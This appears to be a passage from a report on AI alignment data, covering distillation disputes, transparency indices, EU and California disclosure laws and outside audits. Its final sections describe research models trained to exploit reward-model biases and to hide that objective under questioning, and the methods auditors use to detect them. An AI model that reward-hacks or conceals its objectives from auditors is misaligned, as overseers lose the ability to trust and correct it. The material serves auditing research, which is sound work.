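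No user could have noticed Anthropic's errors in a chat, so the public depended on the company to find and report them. Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger one. If each input had an 8% chance of containing the error, such a check would find at least one case more than 99.9% of the time. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

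## Copying through the API and the competitive case for secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their reward models private, but any paying customer can ask GPT or Claude to grade answers. These requests usually go through an application programming interface (API), and a developer can collect the replies as preference data for its own model. Training one model on the outputs or judgements of another is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, but most forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing product.

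Developers' main commercial reason for keeping alignment data secret is the fear that a rival will copy their work. The protection that secrecy gives them depends partly on what rivals can already learn through the API.

### How GPT-4's judgements entered open reward models

Cui and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a large preference dataset, without paying anyone to compare answers. They took prompts from several existing datasets and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then graded every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) gives the total as 255,864 answers, four for each of about 64,000 prompts.

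Four graded answers make six pairs, so the dataset could yield 384,000 comparisons. Lambert describes a simpler method that pairs the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. This leaves about 64,000 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the winner in each. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to predict GPT-4's choices. An assistant trained with that reward model, or directly on the pairs with DPO, learns to write answers that GPT-4 would rate highly and can also pick up GPT-4's biases.

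Cui and colleagues tested their reward model on four sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and concluded that GPT-4's feedback was highly consistent with human preferences. Ai2's researchers then found GPT-4's feedback more useful for training than Anthropic's human data. According to *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, DPO raised the average score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 1.3 points with HH-RLHF and by 2.9 points with UltraFeedback. Switching from DPO to reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback added another 1.2 points.

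The assistants trained with reinforcement learning scored well on AlpacaEval but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". AlpacaEval also uses a language model to judge responses, so it may reward the same habits as the model that graded the training data.

UltraFeedback did not reveal OpenAI's own reward models. GPT-4's grades reflected the grading prompt as well as everything in its training. The DPO formula could recover more of the reward behind an assistant, but it also needs the model's probabilities from before it was trained on that reward, which API customers can't normally get. Open developers got a finished assistant's grades, but not the rubrics, labelling instructions or relative weights of the signals used to train it.

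GPT-4's grades were also fairly easy to replace. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which still used the dataset as a baseline, reports that training a model with DPO on the original pairs raised its average on four benchmarks by 0.037, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was almost the same, 0.036, with new answers, pairs chosen by UltraFeedback's method and a large language model as the judge. Another way of choosing pairs raised the average by 0.137. But a reward model trained on those pairs gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.295 for the original pairs, so the best data for DPO was not the best for training a reward model.

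### What the terms forbid and how companies enforce them

Most leading providers, including Anthropic, explicitly ban customers from distilling their models, as John Liu reported for CNN in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that academics still often distil commercial models for research, and that most people in the field consider this legitimate as long as the result doesn't compete with the original. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic objected to the campaigns they detected because the aim was to train competing models, which the companies treated as a breach of contract.

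The rule therefore depends on the customer's purpose, which is seldom clear from a single request. Open developers have also had some leeway in practice. The *RLHF roundup* post expressed optimism about their chances of catching up because they could use synthetic data more readily, "without the threat of substantial litigation from OpenAI" or another leading provider. Ai2 later used GPT-4.1's judgements in Olmo 3 and disclosed this publicly.

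Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the outlet's reporting, gives one reason American companies have lobbied their government instead of suing Chinese developers. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A company that sued would also have to prove who was behind accounts opened under false names.

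Companies enforce their terms mainly by blocking requests and closing accounts. Anthropic uses software to detect suspicious patterns and can require users to verify their identity. These measures have had mixed success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

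Enforcement also affects researchers who study the models. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because the people behind fraudulent accounts often exploited them. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which makes copied conversations less useful for training but also leaves legitimate researchers with less of that reasoning to examine.

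### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

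DeepSeek's exchanges made up less than 1% of the total but are the most relevant to reward models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic does not say how many exchanges were of this kind. Even if all 150,000 were, and each produced one judgement, DeepSeek would have collected fewer than the 166,353 comparisons in HH-RLHF, though Claude was probably a much better judge than the crowdworkers or GPT-4 had been.

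Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to produce alignment data for different values, rather than copying Claude's.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the number of exchanges between April and June at 28.8 million. In its September report, Anthropic gives a much higher count for May to July and accuses seven developers in all. The daily averages below are calculated from the totals in that report.

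| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who copied most, and DeepSeek's two weeks may have been unusually busy. Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies. It alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records.

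Most of this activity targeted Claude's reasoning and its work on programming and other long tasks. But Anthropic reports that Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers, and that Zhipu had it filter training data and write tasks, solutions and tests. A developer would normally need labellers or an expensive reward pipeline for such work.

Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training, including some that contained passwords and company documents. If this is accurate, the copying created privacy problems as serious as those of publishing real conversations, and the customers affected didn't know that Anthropic was receiving their data.

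### Replies and doubts

Liu asked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for comment, but the CNN report includes no reply from them. Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

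China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

The ministry was responding to an advisory that three American security agencies had published on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's September list. The advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not be fully independent of it, because OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global.

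Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and in some cases from information shared by other companies. It expressed high confidence in the results but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check its findings. Anthropic also had a political interest in the accusations, because it has long supported limiting China's access to advanced chips and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. Fudan University (2026) pointed out this connection in a commentary.

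How much the copying helped is less certain than whether it happened. Toner found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought this was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they had kept up. She also pointed to real innovation by Chinese researchers and to other ways of obtaining secrets. She testified in April, before Anthropic published its largest counts. By contrast, the American agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies are equipped to do for their own models.

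American companies also disagree about the remedy. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unauthorised data collection. In August, Meta said it had used distillation to train its open-weight model Muse Glimmer. These companies have commercial reasons to defend open models, just as Anthropic has reasons to restrict copying.

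### Testing the competitive argument

The argument for keeping alignment data secret rests on four claims:

1. Alignment data is expensive to produce.
2. A rival that obtained it could use it to improve its own model.
3. The developer would lose customers or its technical lead as a result.
4. Secrecy keeps the data out of rivals' hands.

Alignment data can be expensive, but the cost varies widely. Vendors charge a lot for human comparisons, whereas UltraFeedback needed no human labellers. Lambert writes that, besides comparisons, developers now use human work mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. These tasks are probably harder to replace than ordinary comparisons, which may be why Zhipu wanted Claude to write them.

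Whether a rival could use the data depends on what kind it is. Comparisons work best on-policy, meaning that the answers compared come from the model being trained, so Anthropic's comparisons of Claude's answers would be less useful for training Qwen. Lambert cautions that this need for on-policy data "is not well documented". Comparisons can still be useful for other models. Meta used Anthropic's comparisons in a commercial product, and Goodfire used Ai2's to improve Llama's general performance.

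Example answers don't have this problem, because a developer trains a base model to imitate them without comparing them with the model's own answers. Rubrics, environments and graders also transfer easily, because the rival's model produces the answers and the borrowed grader scores them. A company that published its current rubrics could help a competitor more than one that published its old comparisons.

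API access also avoids the on-policy problem. If DeepSeek asks Claude to grade DeepSeek's own answers, the data is on-policy for DeepSeek, unlike any dataset of Claude's answers that Anthropic could publish. Keeping a reward model private does not stop rivals from using the company's assistant as a grader.

There is little evidence on whether a leading developer would lose its position by publishing alignment data. NVIDIA, Ai2 and Skywork have all released such data without obvious harm, but NVIDIA earns its money from processors, Ai2 is a non-profit, and none of the three is a leading developer. Anthropic is one now, but it released HH-RLHF before it had a commercial assistant to protect. The developers with the most to lose don't publish, so past releases can't show what would happen if they did.

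Anthropic's accusations are better evidence of a competitive risk, but only from copying Claude's outputs. The company reports that distillation in its own research produced large gains in programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It does not give details of those experiments or estimate how many customers it has lost. A rival would also gain something different from copying Claude's solutions than from learning how Anthropic trains its reward models.

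Secrecy only partly protects alignment data, because the data can leak in other ways. Toner told the Senate that the hackers who broke into the data vendor Mercor took four terabytes of data, much of it probably usable for training advanced models. She added that researchers who change jobs take methods with them, some of which can be explained in a single sentence. A company deciding whether to share something with an auditor or the public should therefore compare the risk that sharing adds with the risk that the information has already leaked or soon will.

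Still, secrecy makes copying slower and more expensive. Anthropic can block a customer who sends suspicious requests, but it can't take back a dataset once someone has downloaded it. A rival using the API also sees only Claude's verdicts, not the labelling instructions and reward weights behind them.

The competitive argument is strongest for rubrics, environments and graders in current use, because a rival could apply them to its own model immediately. It is much weaker for old comparisons and for statements of what a model should do. Toner similarly considers training recipes and full datasets commercially sensitive, but thinks developers could disclose the goals their models are trained to pursue, and how they rank conflicting values, without losing competitiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a version of this information.

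### Whether secrecy or sharing is safer

Secrecy could also make AI safer by giving a careful developer more time to test its models before careless rivals catch up. This works only if the developer spends that time on safety, which a longer lead does not guarantee. Anthropic's accusations suggest that copying can shorten a lead, but they don't show how a developer would use a longer one.

Anthropic also argues that copied models are dangerous in themselves, because the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude do not transfer to them. In its research, a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges barely mentioned those subjects. The argument is plausible, since a company that collects solutions to programming problems has little reason to collect refusals. But Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, and others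 cannot repeat the research without the details.

Another of Anthropic's observations supports protecting models directly. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable models, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse than its Opus models. Zhipu gave up when the safeguards interfered, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The safeguards on Fable's answers stopped this attempt, which keeping Anthropic's training data secret would not have done.

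If distillation copies abilities without safeguards, that is also a reason to publish safety data. A rival that already has the abilities could use another company's refusal examples and safety rubrics to add protections it would otherwise have to develop itself, and would learn little about programming or science from them. Bai and colleagues had a similar concern when they warned in 2022 against treating alignment as a competitive advantage.

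Meta used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons for Llama 2, which is the clearest evidence that rivals will use published safety data, although it doesn't show how much safer the comparisons made the assistant. A developer that doesn't want an assistant to refuse harmful requests can ignore this data or train a model to do the opposite. Detailed safety rubrics could also help people find requests that the rules don't cover.

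Sharing general preference data may make other models less safe, as Ai2's preference pairs did in Goodfire's tests on Llama. Before publishing alignment data to make other companies' models safer, a developer should train an unrelated model on it and check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

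## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and disclosure laws

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much alignment data to publish. They now face outside pressure from a public ranking of companies by how much they disclose, and from laws in the European Union and California that require summaries of training data.

### How the index scores post-training

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

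For the 2025 index, the team asked 23 companies for reports on their practices. Seven (30%) submitted one, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, compared with 74% of the companies contacted in 2024. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team collected public information itself with some help from an AI agent. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into answering.

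These indicators are the most relevant to alignment data:

| Indicator | What a company has to disclose |
|---|---|
| New human-generated data sources | The five largest sources of data that people made for the model |
| Instructions for data generation | What it told those people to do |
| Data laborer practices | Their pay, locations and protections |
| Usage data used in training | The five largest sources of data from its own products |
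| Synthetic data sources | The five largest sources of data written by AI |
| Model dependencies | Any model it built on, such as the teacher in distillation |
| Model objectives | What each stage of training optimises |
| Capabilities taxonomy | The abilities it optimised for in post-training |

A company that scored on all eight would have published more about its post-training than most developers do. But none of the 100 definitions mentions reward models, rubrics or the relative weights of reward signals. The indicator on model objectives comes closest, but a company could probably satisfy it by saying that it trains the assistant to score highly on a reward model, without describing which responses the reward model favors.

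The index also measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that publishes low pay rates scores the same as one that publishes high rates. Part of the improvement in scores in 2024 came from companies clarifying that they used no human labour.

### The 2025 scores

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

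The two averages are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored low. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies did disclose less than before. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta's report on Llama 2 had given the size of every weekly batch of comparisons.

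DeepSeek scored 32. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points between the two editions, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. These three companies and Amazon averaged about 40. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

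Several of the general findings reveal how the leading developers did on indicators related to post-training:

- IBM was the only company to describe its training data well enough for others to replicate it and to let outsiders such as auditors examine it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek therefore missed both points.
- OpenAI and Google scored nothing on basic information about their models, a category that includes whether the developer distilled the model from another.
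- Anthropic scored on almost everything that OpenAI did. The only two exceptions were rewards for reporting flaws and the policy on keeping user data, so OpenAI did not beat Anthropic on any indicator in the table above.
- No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, the question that Wang raised about Skywork's reward models.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for upstream resources as the other nine, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. These points cover computing power and energy as well as data, so the gap is not only about data.

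The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored an average of 50, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. But the whole lead comes from IBM and from AI21 Labs, which scored 66. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half and averaged 30, below the closed developers' average. These three companies let anyone download their models but publish little about how they trained them.

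The December 2025 edition of the index appears to be the latest. Will Orr, a critic of disclosure laws, was still citing it at the end of October 2026.

### The European Union's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers have to use an official template, which the European Commission released with guidance in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The duty also applies to open-source models.

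Preference data therefore falls within the law. A company that pays people to label data, or uses human feedback in reinforcement learning, must describe that data in the form's section for "other sources". The description can be a short narrative. The form has no field for the number of comparisons, the vendor, the labelling instructions or any rubric.

The rules on AI feedback are more specific. A company that trains on another model's outputs, including through distillation or AI feedback, must name that other model if it is on the EU market. Ai2 would have to name GPT-4.1 as one of the judges behind Olmo 3's preference pairs if it placed Olmo 3 on the EU market. If Anthropic's accusations are correct and DeepSeek trained a model for that market on Claude's grades, DeepSeek would have to name Claude. The Commission expects such disclosures to help companies find out how others have used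 their models.

If a model is not on the market, a company provides only "information" about it and sometimes a general description of its training data, even if the model is the company's own. A private reward model may fall into this category because it provides AI feedback, but the notice does not mention reward models or require companies to publish them.

Companies must also name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind, such as text, that went into the model. They only have to describe smaller datasets in general terms. Most preference datasets are far too small to reach the threshold. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per comparison, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 contains about 81 million tokens, and even a public collection as large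 as Skywork's 26 million pairs would contain only 52 billion.

Companies answer yes or no to whether they trained on users' conversations with their models, and describe the products involved. These answers would reveal little about rewards. For example, if OpenAI had already answered yes before its GPT-4o update added a thumbs-up signal, the new signal would not have changed the answer. Companies have to update the summary, normally every six months, when they train further on data that changes its content, but they can change the weight of a reward without using new data.

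### Trade secrets and enforcement in the EU

Under Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should take trade secrets into account. The Commission applied this when it designed the form, which requires the most detail about public datasets and very little about licensed ones. For licensed data, companies only confirm that a licence exists and give the type of content. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data, and the notice protects "the precise manner" in which they curate data and train models. This protection covers much of what an outsider would want to know about post-training, such as which comparisons a company discarded and how it combined its rewards.

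Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the inclusion of post-training but criticises the lack of detail. Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the Commission chose broad ranges. For text, the options are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A company reports one range for all its text, so readers cannot separate the few million tokens of preference data from the trillions used in pretraining.

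The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect in August 2025 for new models, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from the major providers, although many of them had released updated models since August 2025.

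The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documentation and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Later that month, the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks about complying, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. So officials may learn more about a company's training than the public does. But the office will not check individual works in the training data, and Article 53(1)(d) still makes only the summary public.

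### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines training to include fine-tuning, testing and validation. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post documentation again before releasing any update that materially changes how a system works, including updates made by fine-tuning.

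The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering 12 topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, how the developer cleaned them and why, and whether it used synthetic data.

One of the topics applies particularly well to preference data, because the developer must describe the types of labels in any labeled dataset. A company that trained on comparisons would therefore have to explain that the labels record which answer a person or a model preferred. Comparisons used only to train a reward model are probably covered as well, because the summary includes datasets "used in the development" of the system. The EU form has no similar field.

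The law applies less clearly to the other parts of a reward pipeline. A reward model is not a dataset, and the 12 topics do not include labelling instructions or rubrics. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could read the duty more broadly, but a developer that omitted this material would have a good defence.

| Material | EU summary | California documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference data | Covered, by a short description | Covered, including the types of labels |
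| AI feedback | Covered, with the names of models on the EU market | Covered at least as synthetic data, without naming the model |
| Labelling instructions | No field for them | Not listed |
| Reward models | Perhaps a description, but not the weights | Not listed, though their training data probably counts |
| Rubrics | No field for them | Not listed |
| Weights between rewards | No field for them | Not listed |

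AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets, but legislators addressed that concern by weakening the disclosure requirement. According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier draft required a description of each dataset. The legislature replaced this with a high-level summary because a developer's choice of datasets might be proprietary, and competitors might infer from a detailed account exactly which data it had used.

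This change left it unclear how general a summary can be. ECJ predicts that some developers will claim one summary of all their datasets is enough, but says this arguably defeats the purpose of the law. For instance, a list of owners is of little use to readers if it doesn't show who owns which dataset. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so developers have less reason to fear the consequences of an incomplete disclosure than they do in the EU.

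### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have posted documents to comply with AB 2013. Both companies list general categories, such as public information, data from partners, synthetic data, and data from users or human evaluators, but neither names any datasets, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Anthropic follows the law's list of topics more closely and gives more context for each.

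According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), OpenAI's summary mentions post-training mainly by referring to human-labelled data and user data. This confirms that people label some of the data, which OpenAI had already explained voluntarily in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. That paper also gave the number of contractors, the number of prompts they ranked and how often they agreed. The leaked Project Lily instructions show more about what OpenAI's labellers reward than the legally required summary does.

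Google and Mistral have used similarly general language in their documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's statement that its data includes "user interactions with the model", subject to its terms and users' settings. Mistral says it trained on users' inputs and outputs from two products, Le Chat and AI Studio. This is useful to those users, but a company can use conversations as example answers, as ratings for a reward model or as prompts, and each use affects the assistant differently.

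### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that its datasets, and how it uses them, are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

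The suit relies on the US Constitution. According to Orr, xAI claims that forcing it to reveal trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment, which prevents the government from taking private property without compensation, and that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reports that the suit also includes a claim under the Fourteenth Amendment.

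xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 because the company had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land (2026) reported. He did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. In July, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in the case. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument that a few large companies control information about how their systems work, and that disclosure helps people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins reported in *9th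 Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic make xAI's trade-secret claim look weak. If a developer can comply by publishing a page of general categories, it reveals almost nothing a competitor could use. But nobody has tested in court whether those summaries comply. If California required an account of every dataset, the documents would be more useful to the public, but xAI's claim would also be more credible. More useful disclosure requirements therefore carry more legal risk, which is a problem for anyone who wants to extend the law to rubrics or reward models.

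### Orr's criticism of dataset lists

Orr doubts that more detailed lists would do much good. He argues that people can know what a dataset contains without knowing why a company included that data or how anyone could contest the decision. He says people build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and the documentation written afterwards turns those decisions into a tidy story. He compares the current summaries to "transparency theater", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

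One of his examples is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers select pages. Earlier research found that crawler selection can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. A list of websites would not reveal how they were selected. Orr adds that companies also mostly don't disclose how they label data or judge whether it is suitable.

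His criticism applies even more strongly to alignment data, because its labels are judgements. "Human-labelled data" would accurately describe both InstructGPT's training comparisons and its final evaluations, although the labellers followed different priorities in each. A summary that listed only the size and source of the data would omit that difference.

But Orr's argument is weaker when a developer publishes the data itself. Goodfire found the safety fault in Ai2's preference pairs by examining the pairs, and Ai2's stated reasons for its method would not have revealed it alone. The EU and California laws don't require companies to release the kind of data Goodfire examined or the reasons Orr wants.

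### The case for modest duties

There is still a practical case for laws that require little disclosure. Such laws are useful only if companies comply, and many have been slow to complete even the EU's short form. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) draws on experience with nutrition labels to show how hard it is to enforce rules about disclosing training data. A longer form would give the AI Office more to check when it has not yet obtained the basic summaries from every company.

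Simple answers are also easier to disprove. If a company denied that it trained on users' conversations, a contractor's documents like those from Project Lily could show that it had lied, and in the EU it could face a fine. An explanation of why the company preferred one dataset to another would be much harder to check. Orr's own point about tidy stories written afterwards suggests that a law requiring companies to give reasons might mostly produce more of these stories.

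Companies can also use modest duties as an excuse to do no more. The largest companies' middling scores in the index suggest that they aim for an acceptable level of transparency, and an easy legal minimum could become that level. Open Future was therefore right to warn about watered-down detail, even if the Commission was also right to start with a form that companies could complete.

Labelling instructions would be a good next thing to require companies to disclose. A company has to write them before labelling starts, so dated copies would record its decisions as it made them. Everyone who works on the project has already seen them, and a law could use the definition in the index's indicator on instructions for data generation. Companies would probably object that their instructions are trade secrets, and the Commission's promise to protect how they curate data would support that objection.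 A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring only the general priorities, such as whether labellers should put truthfulness before helpfulness, and leaving out detailed rules and examples.

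## Confidential access for outside auditors

Confidential access for auditors protects trade secrets and users' conversations, but it helps the public only if auditors see enough to find faults and are allowed to report them. An Anthropic experiment published in March 2025 tested what auditors need to see. Negotiations over what they may report began in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI started admitting outside evaluators.

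### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models even when people would prefer a different answer. They first taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all of which were invented. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The team then trained the model to hide its objective when asked about it.

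Four teams of researchers tried to discover the objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the model's weights and a sample of its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send requests through the API, failed. A summary by United Nations University also reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on the audits, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some auditors failed even after tens of researcher-hours. Neither figure shows how much time access to the weights and data saved.

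The result fits the idea that auditors need more than an API, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the API team a quarter of the time. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which of the two they needed. A later Anthropic study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), explains why it is hard to repeat the game with more people. Auditors vary in skill, experts are scarce, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

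### An open copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. They first trained it on invented documents that describe the biases. Next, they collected answers that exploited the biases to different degrees and had a language model score each answer by how many relevant biases it exploited. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt over the two lowest-scoring ones. A final round of DPO trained it to conceal its objective when questioned.

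An automated interrogator could get the model to confess before that final round, but confessions almost disappeared afterwards, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. If a developer trained a model this way, deliberately or not, outsiders would have little chance of learning about the fault by asking the model.

Two indirect methods from the original game also stopped working. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, which could reveal something about the biases because the concealment training covered only the assistant's side of the conversation. It did so in 1.2% of samples from the original model, which gives about a 70% chance of at least one revelation in 100 samples. In the other, the model continues a third-person description of the assistant, which worked in 11.4% of samples. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the open copy. Such methods depend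 on gaps in the concealment training, which a developer may have closed.

Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. Goodfire had trained it on the ordinary Llama model. One feature became active when the altered model quoted a country's population, added needless decimal places or recommended a film, although these habits came from different biases. The researchers did not run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether this feature would have led a team to the objective. Others can use the released files to investigate, as *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* has begun to do.

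Neither experiment tested access to the reward itself. The language model that scored answers for the open copy needed a list of the biases to count them, so an auditor who could read its instructions would probably have found the objective in minutes. A real reward model contains no such list, but an auditor who suspected a bias towards chocolate could swap the word for another and compare the scores. Outsiders could have done the same for "goblin" with access to OpenAI's Nerdy reward.

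### Whether better tools replace training data

Kocher and colleagues looked for the open copy's biases without using its training data. Their method, Diff Mining, runs ordinary web text through the model as it was before and after training. At each position in the text, both versions give every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. For each token, the method calculates

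change = score after training − score before training

With the recommended settings, it examines 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. It then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. A model trained to exploit a bias about chocolate may give "chocolate" a slightly higher score even in unrelated text.

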